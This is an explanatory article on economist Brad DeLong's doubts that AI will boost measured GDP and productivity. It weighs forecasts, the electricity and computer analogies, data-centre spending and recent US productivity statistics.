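# Brad DeLong's doubts about an AI-driven boom in productivity and growth

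## What does DeLong expect AI to do to economic growth?

Brad DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2025 in his newsletter, *Grasping Reality*, that current AI will benefit its users but add little to measured GDP in the short and medium run. He works on growth over centuries. He was a Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Treasury in the Clinton administration and wrote the economic history *Slouching Towards Utopia*, according to the notes to The AI Metagame's *Interview with Brad DeLong*. He and Summers examined an earlier technology boom in *The ‘New Economy’*, which asked after the Nasdaq crash how much computing and data communications would matter in the long run.

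Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so GDP grows either because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined. If a firm gives every worker a second machine and output per hour goes up, labour productivity has risen, but TFP has risen only if output grew by more than the extra machines can explain. Economists therefore usually measure a new technology's contribution by TFP growth.

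A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), such technologies also raise productivity growth for many years, unlike ordinary innovations. DeLong has not been consistent about whether AI is a general-purpose technology.

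### The forecasts that DeLong doubts

Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, would raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, said that annual GDP growth could rise by 3 to 4 percentage points between 2024 and 2040. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu cited both figures in a May 2024 Project Syndicate column disputing them.

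People in the AI industry predict much faster growth. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) list several of these predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas advise readers to convert such rates into levels before judging them, because differences that look small compound. The table shows these levels, assuming growth without AI would be 2% a year.

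| Forecast | Effect of AI on growth | GDP after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | none | 122 |
| Acemoglu, endorsed by DeLong | 1% in total over ten years | 123 |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in total over ten years | 130 |
| Moll and Imas's "more reasonable baseline" | growth of 4 to 5% a year | 148 to 163 |
| McKinsey, as Acemoglu reports it | 3 to 4 extra points a year | 163 to 179 |
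| Amodei | growth of 10 to 15% a year | 259 to 405 |
| Aschenbrenner | growth of 30% a year | 1,379 |

Goldman Sachs is much closer to DeLong than to Amodei. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's own economists, models three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Even in this paper, growth is in Amodei's range only in the extreme path, where it reaches 15% and AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

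DeLong responds by name to McKinsey, whose promise of trillions of dollars a year he treats as the standard optimistic story, and to the economist Torsten Slok, who expected productivity gains within quarters. To support his case, he also quotes Amodei on AI companies that spend too much, but he does not address Amodei's growth forecast. The forecasts from Goldman Sachs, Amodei and Aschenbrenner are examples of the kind DeLong doubts, though he does not rebut them individually.

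### What DeLong has written since June 2025

DeLong set out most of his position in two posts on 24 June 2025. The longer one is *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology: The Ghost in the GDP Machine*. MAMLM is his abbreviation for "modern advanced machine-learning models", which include chatbots and systems for prediction and classification. He classed AI with steam, electricity and the computer, and expected its benefits to be "real but delayed, broad but uneven". He also accepted Acemoglu's estimate that the AI of the day would add perhaps 1% to US GDP over a decade. He thought that scenarios in which AI creates new industries and forms of organisation were still speculative, though they might happen in time.

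Later that day, in *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, DeLong was blunter. He expected AI to have a minimal effect on measured GDP in the short and medium run, and a positive but limited effect on human welfare. He was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who considered an invention on the scale of the microprocessor the low case for language models. DeLong put them far below the microprocessor, at about the level of the spreadsheet. A chatbot gives people an easy way to access stores of text and data in ordinary language, much as a spreadsheet gives them an easy way to do structured calculation. He saw no sign that language models were or would become more than that.

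By August, in *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences*, DeLong (2025) was calling the AI boom the main prop of the American expansion, without which the economy would be close to stall speed. This is consistent with his low forecast, which concerns the gains from using AI. Building a data centre counts towards GDP as investment in the year of construction, whether or not anybody later becomes more productive by using it.

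DeLong's most open-minded statement came on 7 November 2025, in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*. He took up the economist Bill Janeway's idea of a "productive bubble", in which speculators pay for infrastructure and many lose their money, but the infrastructure remains for others to use. DeLong thought about half of the AI boom fitted this pattern. He considered the rest new, including a change in how people get information that he compared to literacy. He said he could not see the future, but that policy on competition, energy and data would decide whether "a broad productivity growth acceleration" followed.

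Four weeks later, on 5 December, he was more confident. DeLong (2025), in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, expected the companies that sell language models to do badly and the public to be left with better weather forecasts, new antibiotics, cheap models and upgraded power grids. He gave no figure for growth.

In March 2026 DeLong narrowed the claim again, writing in *Rashomon-AI* that language models so far looked like modest workflow aids for a technically skilled minority, not like electrification. Much of his evidence was the experience of one physicist, Chad Orzel, who is at ease with code and mathematics but had still found little use for AI in his work. Surveys also supported this view, finding that most students and academics had tried chatbots, mainly for brainstorming, light editing and summaries. This is thin evidence for a judgement about a whole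 economy, and it ages quickly, since Orzel described his attempts in October 2025 and February 2026. By September 2026 Moll and Imas, who also doubt explosive economic growth, thought that an explosion in AI capabilities was already under way.

DeLong's later 2026 posts deal more with profits than with growth, and they do not raise the GDP forecast. In *Inference Is Unlikely to Ever Be a Low Marginal Cost Operational Node* (1 June), he saw no path to high profits for OpenAI or Anthropic because, unlike with ordinary software, serving one more customer never becomes nearly free. He also called it "simply crazy" to believe that these systems were on course to reach human level within about a decade. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?* (August), he compared the industry to airlines, which are immensely useful to passengers but barely profitable to run.

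### Late but large, or merely modest?

DeLong makes two different claims in these posts. One is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so its gains will be large but late. The other is that language models are about as important an invention as the spreadsheet, so their gains will stay modest. He published both on the same day, and they are hard to tell apart for the next ten years because both predict small gains over that period.

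The two claims differ in what they predict after the first decade. On the "late but large" claim, such technologies start slowly; the economist Paul David found that American factories took about half a century to reorganise around electric power. Growth then picks up once firms have made the complementary investment, meaning the spending on reorganisation, skills and equipment needed to make the technology productive. On the spreadsheet claim, firms adopt a useful tool, output settles a little higher than it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate with no later acceleration.

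In an invented example, AI raises GDP by 1% by 2035. If it then adds one percentage point to growth every year until 2050, GDP ends up about 17% higher than it would have been without AI. If it adds nothing more to growth after 2035, GDP in 2050 is still 1% higher. A reader who knows only that DeLong expects AI to have little effect on GDP by 2035 cannot tell which of these outcomes he has in mind.

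His distinction between language models and the wider family of MAMLMs partly resolves this. He compares only language models to the spreadsheet, and he has always rated the family's prediction and classification systems highly. The family could therefore be a general-purpose technology even if chatbots are not. But in *Rashomon-AI* he blurred the distinction by applying his "modest workflow aids" verdict to MAMLMs in general, and "especially" to language models. Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to have all the marks of a general-purpose technology.

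The two claims also rest on different evidence. "Late but large" depends on how slowly organisations change, so it could be true however much the models improve. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, holds a version of it. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that its capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, but still expects it to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

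The spreadsheet claim is the more vulnerable of the two because it depends on the models themselves staying limited. DeLong wrote that their lack of judgement was not going to change. In the June 2026 post he relied on a calculation by the engineering writer Paolo Perrone: an AI agent that gets each step right 85% of the time will finish a ten-step task only about 20% of the time. The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent and nobody, including the agent, catches them. The result is also very sensitive to the starting figure. At 99% a step, the agent would finish the same task about 90% of the time.

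DeLong's history of growth suggests that a "large" effect from AI may be smaller than the word implies. In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession* (February 2026), DeLong puts technological progress since 1875 at about 2% a year, which doubles efficiency every 35 years. This progress is very uneven, because in each generation about four-fifths of the economy becomes a quarter more efficient, while an upheaval makes the remaining fifth at least five times as efficient. Weighted by size, these changes produce the doubling (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2). DeLong thinks the upheaval has now reached the learned professions, including his own. On this account, the 2% already includes the effects of great inventions, so AI could transform the work of lawyers, programmers and professors while the growth rate stayed about the same. Growth at Amodei's 10% would require something unprecedented in the period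 since 1875.

### Why the data-centre boom does not persuade him

The obvious objection to DeLong's view is that some of the world's richest companies are betting their own money against it. He noted in August 2025 that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $400 billion on data centres in 2026. Firms do not normally build on that scale unless they expect customers to find the output worth paying for. By this reasoning, the spending should be a sign of growth to come.

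DeLong argues that Google, Meta and Amazon are spending on AI to protect their existing profits. Google has a near-monopoly in search, Meta in social networks and Amazon in online shopping, and each makes very large profits from it. An assistant that people talk to could come between those companies and their users, and its owner could then take the profits. Executives remember what the iPhone did to Nokia and BlackBerry, so they build their own assistants and give them away to keep any newcomer from earning enough to challenge them. In *Monopoly Profits, AI Arms Races*, DeLong recalls that Microsoft did the same in the 1990s, when it gave away its Internet Explorer browser and deprived its rival Netscape of revenue.

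If this is right, the spending can make sense for the companies even if the assistants earn nothing. Its size then reflects how much existing profit they could lose, and is a poor guide to how much new output AI will create. In December 2025 DeLong named Google, Facebook and Amazon as companies defending their profits, and by August 2026 he had added Microsoft.

DeLong infers these motives from the companies' incentives, but there is evidence for a simpler explanation, which is that they are building to meet demand. Thompson, whom he quotes at length in *Rashomon-AI*, points out that businesses willingly pay for software that makes their employees more productive, and that every big cloud company reports more demand for computing than it can supply. A company with more paying customers than it can serve has reason to build even without a defensive motive. The defensive explanation also implies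 that users would want AI products, since nobody spends hundreds of billions to keep out a product that users would not want. DeLong's argument is a good reason not to treat the boom as proof of coming growth, but it is not evidence that growth will fail to come.

He has been less consistent about what would happen if the boom ended badly. In December 2025 he expected a crash to resemble the one in 2000, painful for shareholders but bearable for everyone else, provided that equity and venture capital rather than debt had funded most of the building. Debt can spread the damage further than equity because borrowers who default pass their losses to lenders, who may then cut off credit to firms that have nothing to do with AI.

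That condition was already weakening when he wrote. A month earlier, IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025) had estimated the need for investment-grade bonds, those of borrowers with good credit ratings, at about $1.5 trillion over five years. The software company Oracle alone had just issued $18 billion of bonds and taken out a private loan of $38 billion. By July 2026 AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, according to figures quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). That share is hard to reconcile with DeLong's description of the funding as "overwhelmingly" equity, although it does not mean that bonds pay for half of the data centres, and borrowers with good ratings are the least likely to default. DeLong sounded more pessimistic by March 2026, when he listed 2008 as well as 1999 among the precedents for an AI bust.

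DeLong also acknowledges that he has underrated companies before. In *Rashomon-AI* he recalled thinking it highly likely that the ride-hailing company Uber would fail, because its fares did not cover its costs. But investors covered the losses and regulators looked away for long enough that Uber established itself around the world. DeLong wondered whether he was again underestimating investors' patience, or was now in danger of learning too much from a single case. In August 2026 he also named Google and Facebook as companies he had underrated, although in June he had written that he could see a possible path to lasting high profits for both.

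These were mistakes about which companies would make money. The GDP forecast does not depend on that, since an industry like the airlines could transform work and still earn little for its owners. The mistakes do matter for the defensive-spending argument, which assumes that selling AI models will become a low-margin commodity business. DeLong still believed this in August 2026, but called it "an assumption, not something demonstrated".

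## Do electricity and computers show that AI's gains will come slowly?

DeLong's main reason for expecting late gains from AI is historical. The argument he made in June 2025 comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity.
2. Most of the delay came from reorganising work around the new machines.
3. AI needs a similar reorganisation.
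4. AI's gains will therefore also be late.

DeLong supports the argument with two cases, electric power and the computer. For electricity, he relies on "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 article by Paul David. David used the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity from motion, to explain why computers had by then done little for productivity.

### How electricity changed the factory

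In a factory of the 1870s, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop a room or even the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

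Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but for years owners just replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The next step was "group drive", which used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. Only "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor, let owners get rid of the shafts.

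David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that unit drive saved energy, but its larger benefit was a new kind of factory. Without heavy shafts overhead, the building could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster, and could change one department without shutting down the others.

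All this took about forty years. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery at roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. It passed half only around 1920. Productivity followed a similar timetable. According to David and Wright, TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause.

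Owners waited partly because their old factories still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's 1990 article on this point and also on the time architects and engineers needed to work out new designs for many kinds of factory in many places. The motor was on sale long before the complementary investments in buildings, layouts and expertise had been made.

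Reorganisation is only part of the explanation. Electricity became much cheaper for factories only after about 1914, when large regional utilities replaced small local plants. At about the same time, war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s to the new factories and the new labour market together. The second premise is therefore only partly right, since some of the delay was a wait for cheap power, and some of the surge came from a labour-market shock that had little to do with electricity.

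### How computers repeated the pattern

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow productivity paradox, and productivity growth stayed slow for most of another decade. David reported that American labour productivity grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3% a year between 1950 and 1972.

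Part of David's explanation was that businesses still had too few computers. Computers provided less than 1% of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, and about 14% in 1990, roughly the stage that factory electrification had reached early in the 20th century. Companies also used personal computers much as factories had used the first motors. They added the computers to their existing mainframes, often as little more than terminals. Employees produced better-looking letters and reports, but the organisation of work hardly changed.

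The surge came in the mid-1990s. Labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019). Mary Daly, now president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, was starting her career there at the time. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), she recalls shops and wholesalers that used inventory software to hold less stock, and trucking companies that used satellite navigation to avoid driving empty. More importantly, she found businesses asking how they could redesign production around computers.

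DeLong studied this surge as it happened. In August 2001 DeLong and Summers noted that annual productivity growth had gone from 1% to 2% to 3% since the late 1980s, and asked what the next number would be. They thought 2, 3 and 4 were all defensible and bet on one of the larger ones. Their reasoning rests on a formula for productivity growth in the whole economy:

*p* = *s* × *p*L + (1 − *s*) × *p*R

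Here *p*L is productivity growth in the leading sector, such as computing, *p*R is growth in the rest of the economy, and *s* is the leading sector's share of spending. Suppose productivity grows by 20% a year in the leading sector and 1% elsewhere. The economy's productivity then grows by about 1.4% a year if the leading sector takes 2% of spending and 2.9% if it takes 10%, even though technology advances no faster. DeLong and Summers expected the share to keep rising because each fall in the price of computing had brought new uses.

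The formula also gives a reason for delay that does not depend on reorganisation. A new sector usually makes its fastest progress while it is still too small to affect the total much. In Britain, steam power and textile spinning grew fastest before 1825 but contributed most to national growth in the middle half of the nineteenth century.

In *Do We Have a "New" Macroeconomy?*, DeLong (2002) expected the computer-driven surge in productivity growth to last at least another decade. Instead, growth fell to 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2016. This is a reason for caution about AI, although he misjudged how long a surge would last, and his argument about AI is about how long one takes to begin.

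The 2001 paper also complicates DeLong's comparison of language models to the spreadsheet. In it, he and Summers wrote that the spreadsheet had largely driven the computerisation of American offices in the 1980s, and that the designers of earlier computers had not foreseen it. Those were the years of Solow's paradox, so a tool like the spreadsheet can be an early part of a technology that brings large gains later.

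### Is AI at the same early stage?

DeLong cites a January 2025 McKinsey report to show that AI has barely started on this path. Only 1% of firms in the report described their use of AI as "mature", which he takes to mean that AI had changed how they worked and made decisions. The others, in his view, had plenty of technology but lacked managers with the will and imagination to abandon old routines. The 1% figure is a weak measurement because firms graded themselves, and it is almost two years old. But in February 2026, Daly also described several financial firms that were using AI to review documents and check loan applications without changing the overall process. She compared this to putting an electric motor in a factory built for steam.

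DeLong's other evidence is the experience of the physicist Chad Orzel. In October 2025, Orzel described asking an AI system to put about 150 rows of survey responses in order. It twice invented names and comments. A later attempt worked reasonably well, though with errors along the way. In February 2026, he wrote about administrative jobs such as extracting numbers from badly formatted files. These jobs came up rarely but mattered for budgets and promotions, so he would have to check every number, which would take nearly as long as doing the work himself.

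DeLong reasons that if AI were already a general aid to productivity, people with Orzel's skills would have reorganised their work around it by now. Orzel's case can refute the claim that AI has already transformed the work of every skilled professional. It also shows how the time spent checking can cancel out the time saved, which is likely to happen to other people with rare but important tasks. But we can't judge from one case how common such tasks are. A programmer who does similar work every day, with automatic tests to catch mistakes, may have a very different experience.

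Orzel's experience also does little to support the historical argument that AI will go through a delay like electricity's. A professor can change how he handles a spreadsheet in an afternoon, without the years of reorganisation a company may need. Orzel's main obstacle was unreliable output, which supports the claim that the models are limited, but better models could fix that without any reorganisation.

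Even if AI is following the same path, it is unclear how far along it is. About forty years passed between Edison's commercial lighting in 1879 and the surge of the 1920s. The same wait from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would end in the 2060s. Daly counts from the research of the 1940s and 1950s instead, and thinks the economy may already be well into the delay. Her timeline matches Edison's lighting with the machine learning of the 1990s, so a forty-year wait from that point would end in the 2030s. DeLong's category of MAMLMs also supports an earlier starting date, because it includes some systems older than chatbots.

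David warned against using his comparison to predict dates. He thought it could explain why people should not yet be disappointed in computers, but could not show when a surge would come or whether one would come at all. That depended on decisions companies and governments had yet to make.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify two sources of delay. It takes time to build enough of the new technology to affect the whole economy, and to develop the complementary investments. AI's users avoid much of the first delay, although AI companies must still build data centres. Factories had to wait for power stations and transmission lines, but anyone with a phone or a computer can use a chatbot over existing networks.

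AI adoption has been quick. In the Census Bureau survey that Slok cited in mid-2025, 9% of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to help produce goods or services. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Fortune reported Census figures showing that a quarter of businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The two surveys may have asked different questions, so the exact rise is uncertain. By comparison, electric motors took about twenty years from their first use in a factory to supply 11% of the power, and computers took eleven years to go from under 1% to about 14% of equipment services.

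However, these comparisons overstate how much AI is used. The figures for motors and computers measure how much of the work the machines did, whereas a business can count as an AI user even if AI does very little of its work. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Carollo and colleagues, whose analysis dates mostly from June 2026, concluded that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

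DeLong can therefore reply that companies may use AI without having reorganised around it. Chad Syverson, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, made the same point in August 2026 in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. He argued that companies must train workers, restructure and design new processes before they can collect the gains from AI. Fast adoption gets the technology to companies sooner, but they still have to do this work.

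But AI may be able to do some of that work. AI systems can write the software that connects old databases, draft new procedures and train staff, whereas an electric motor could not draw up a new factory plan or teach anyone to follow it. Ben Thompson, whom DeLong quotes, expects companies to replace some employees with AI agents that work without tiring. He also argues that fewer and fewer people need to know how to use AI well for demand to take off. If a small team with agents can do what once required retraining a whole department, the slowest part of the process becomes much shorter.

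This is the best reason to think that the third premise is wrong, or at least that reorganising work around AI will take less time than reorganising it around electricity did. It applies most clearly to design, programming and training, and less to decisions about who loses authority, who answers for mistakes and which jobs disappear, where disagreement is often the obstacle. DeLong expects AI agents mostly to strengthen managers whose work is already digital and easy to measure. He points out that the telegraph did something similar for railway managers in the nineteenth century, while people kept doing the work that was hard to quantify.

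### A delay is not a small effect

If all three premises are true, AI's gains will come late, but they could still be large, as DeLong's two cases suggest. Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, which in total made productivity about 10% to 35% higher than it would otherwise have been. DeLong accepts an estimate of about 1% for AI's first decade.

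The gains from electricity lasted longer than those from computers. In David and Wright's account, the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s. The computer surge was over in about ten years, and the economist Robert Gordon considers it a one-off interruption of a long decline.

Weak productivity growth in AI's early years would not settle the matter either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American data since 1948 to test whether productivity growth in one decade predicts growth in the next. For labour productivity, growth in the earlier decade explained less than 1% of the variation in the later one. Slow growth today is therefore equally compatible with a later surge and with disappointment. Electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded. Nuclear power, which never became "too cheap to meter", and supersonic passenger jets also inspired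 great hopes but fell short of them. The historical argument gives no way to tell in advance whether AI will succeed or fall short.

A technology can even improve enormously without changing the growth rate much. DeLong and Summers gave the example of artificial light, whose real price fell a thousandfold over two centuries. A middle-class American household in 1800 spent perhaps 4% of its income on light. By 2001 such a household spent less than 1%, although it used more than a hundred times as much light. People used more light as it got cheaper, but not enough to keep up its share of their spending, so lighting became too small a part of the economy for further improvements to matter much. DeLong and Summers thought computers would avoid this because falling prices kept creating new uses for them. AI's effect on growth likewise depends on whether falling prices keep creating new uses for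 it, regardless of how long companies take to reorganise.

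## Why might useful AI not raise measured productivity, and has it?

A tool can save people time on a task without raising output per hour across the economy. In June 2025, DeLong gave two reasons to expect this of AI. Faster writing leaves everyone with more to read, and companies may spend heavily on AI only to sell the same products as before.

### The law of attention conservation

DeLong calls the reading problem the "Silicon Law of Attention Conservation". If AI lets everyone write three times as fast, he reasoned, everyone also has three times as much to read. Workers then save time only if they used to spend more than three-quarters of their time writing.

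Let *w* be the share of working time that goes to writing, and 1 − *w* the share that goes to reading. With AI, the writing takes a third as long and the reading takes three times as long. As a multiple of the old working time, the time needed is:

*T* = *w*/3 + 3(1 − *w*)

*T* is below 1 only when *w* is above 3/4. A press officer who spends 90% of the time writing needs 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 times the old hours, so a 40-hour week shrinks to 24 hours. A manager who spends half the time writing needs about 0.17 + 1.5 = 1.67 times the old hours, so a 40-hour week grows to about 67 hours.

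The loss disappears if AI also triples reading speed. The reading then takes as long as it did before AI, and *T* becomes *w*/3 + (1 − *w*), which is below 1 for anyone who writes at all. The manager's week falls to about 27 hours. Reading 1.8 times as fast would be enough for the manager to break even. Ignoring the extra text would save as much time as tripling reading speed. Chatbots can already summarise long documents, though this saves time only when readers trust the summary enough not to check the original.

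The formula also assumes that a worker writes no more than before while everyone else writes three times as much, which cannot be true of everyone at once. If everybody keeps writing the same amount, nobody has more to read and everybody saves time. If everybody instead writes three times as much, writing takes as long as before and reading takes three times as long. The manager then works twice the old hours and produces three times as much text. Output per hour rises by half if customers pay for that text and value it as before, but it halves if the extra text consists of internal memos that add nothing to what the company sells. The law therefore depends on much of the extra text being worthless.

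A reader of DeLong's post argued that if a company's competitors can also write three times as fast, none of them gains an advantage, so profits rise little and perhaps GDP does too. The argument is right about profit, but little extra profit doesn't imply little extra GDP. Competition usually passes such gains on to customers through lower prices, and the additional goods they buy count as growth. The argument works better for advertising and lawsuits, where each side's extra effort can cancel out the other's.

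### The same parcels, with more workers

DeLong's other reason is that providing AI adds to a company's costs. To sell a product, Amazon needs a website, a warehouse, a truck and people to run them. In the age of AI, he wrote, it will also need a language model, a great many servers and AI programmers. Measured productivity falls because Amazon uses more resources to sell the same product.

Economists measure a company's output by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. An invented retailer, for example, has 100 workers and a value added of $10 million a year. To offer customers an AI assistant, it hires 10 programmers and pays a cloud company $1 million a year for computing. The cloud company needs two more workers to provide the computing and, for simplicity, buys nothing from other companies. The retailer sells the same number of parcels at the same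 prices as before.

| | Value added | Workers | Value added per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer before AI | $10 million | 100 | $100,000 |
| Retailer with AI | $9 million | 110 | $81,800 |
| Cloud company's extra business | $1 million | 2 | $500,000 |
| Both together, with AI | $10 million | 112 | $89,300 |

The retailer's productivity falls by 18%, but this overstates the loss to the economy. The computing is an intermediate input, something one company buys from another to make a final product. The $1 million lowers the retailer's value added and raises the cloud company's by the same amount, so total value added does not change. For the two companies together, productivity falls by 11%, entirely because of the 12 extra workers.

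The example also depends on the assistant replacing nobody. If it lets the retailer manage without 12 of its original workers, productivity returns to its starting level, and any further saving raises it. DeLong accepts that AI could raise measured productivity in this way, as long as companies do not have to rehire people to deal with "AI-slop". AI could also raise it by enabling new products that people will pay for. He thought such products would emerge, but not soon by the standards of financial markets. An assistant that only stops customers from leaving for a rival would fit his argument about defensive spending.

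If the retailer buys servers instead of renting computing, the servers count as investment, like data centres. But they raise American GDP only if they are built in the United States, because GDP excludes imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates the effect by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade. It finds that this spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but that imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters.

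Construction also adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If companies spend $400 billion on data centres this year and the same amount next year, the spending raises the level of GDP in both years but adds nothing to growth in the second.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

DeLong does not think the productivity decline in his Amazon example would be real. He argues that a better measure would include the value customers get from asking for things in ordinary language. This is a form of consumer surplus, the value users get from a product above what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot but gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30, and GDP includes only the $20. GDP can even fall as people become better off, for instance if they use a free chatbot instead of paying a translator.

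DeLong therefore expects AI to be "a very substantial boon" to its users even if GDP hardly changes. He thinks the flood of new writing and culture will greatly improve what people read and watch, given even a slightly effective filter. But in his view they benefit only as long as they stay in control of their own attention.

One reader objected that anyone who relies on unmeasurable benefits "cannot refute its doppelgänger, the unmeasurable, cryptic cost". Another pointed out that Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, so it might earn more from an assistant that steers shoppers towards paid listings than from one that helps them find what they want. DeLong agreed, and predicted that AI funded by advertising would be "a New Fresh Hell". The unmeasured effect on customers in his own example could therefore just as easily be a loss as a gain.

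Economists can partly settle this by offering people money to give up a service for a month and seeing how much they accept. If users demand a lot, they probably benefit a lot. But this method doesn't measure the burden on other people, such as colleagues who have to read what the chatbot wrote, which is what DeLong's attention law is about. Evidence that people value their chatbots highly would support his claim about users without showing that society as a whole gains.

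### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Torsten Slok, whose forecast that gains would come within quarters had prompted DeLong's post, wrote that AI was not yet visible in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. The same month, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the productivity take-off had begun. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its average over the previous decade. He based his argument partly on a revision showing far fewer new jobs than the government had first reported, while output had held up.

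The official figures for 2025 were lower than his estimate. Used Car News reported productivity growth for the year of 2.2% in *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and 2.1% in *Productivity Increased in Q4*, both based on releases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures, like the bureau's other figures below, are for labour productivity in nonfarm business, which excludes farms and government.

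The bureau's release of 5 November 2026 looked better for the optimists. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% from July to September, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8%, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) noted. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% in those three months, which would amount to 3.6% if the pace lasted a whole year.

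Growth over a full year is less erratic, and it has slowed during 2026 despite the strong latest quarter. The investment firm GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* gave 2.9% for the year to the first quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave 2.1% for the year to the third quarter.

The bureau also revises its figures by amounts that matter for this debate. The table compares different official estimates for the same periods.

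| Period | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, annual rate | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.0 |
| 2025 as a whole | 2.1% | 2.2% | 0.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.7 |
| Business cycle since the end of 2019, per year | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.2 |

The 1% gain that DeLong expects over a decade is about 0.1 percentage points a year, no more than any of these differences. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged, which raised measured productivity. An AI effect as small as the one DeLong predicts would be impossible to detect in such data.

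### How much of this growth comes from AI?

In a Federal Reserve staff paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far. They accepted that productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but thought this probably reflected factors that predated the spread of generative AI. The paper assesses data on investment, prices and adoption, but for productivity it discusses existing research, so its conclusion is more a judgement about the evidence than a new measurement of AI's effect. The analysis dates from June, before the strong third quarter.

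The paper supports DeLong's doubts about AI's present effect on productivity, but not his view of how limited language models are. Its authors think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may increase over the next several years as companies learn to use it better.

Changes in who is working can also raise average productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Temporary employment also fell sharply. If eight workers produce $100 an hour each and two produce $40 each, the average is $88. If the two leave, the average rises to $100, although nobody produces more than before. GSFM adds that spending on AI equipment raises output while requiring little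 labour, so output per hour rises whether or not anyone uses AI well.

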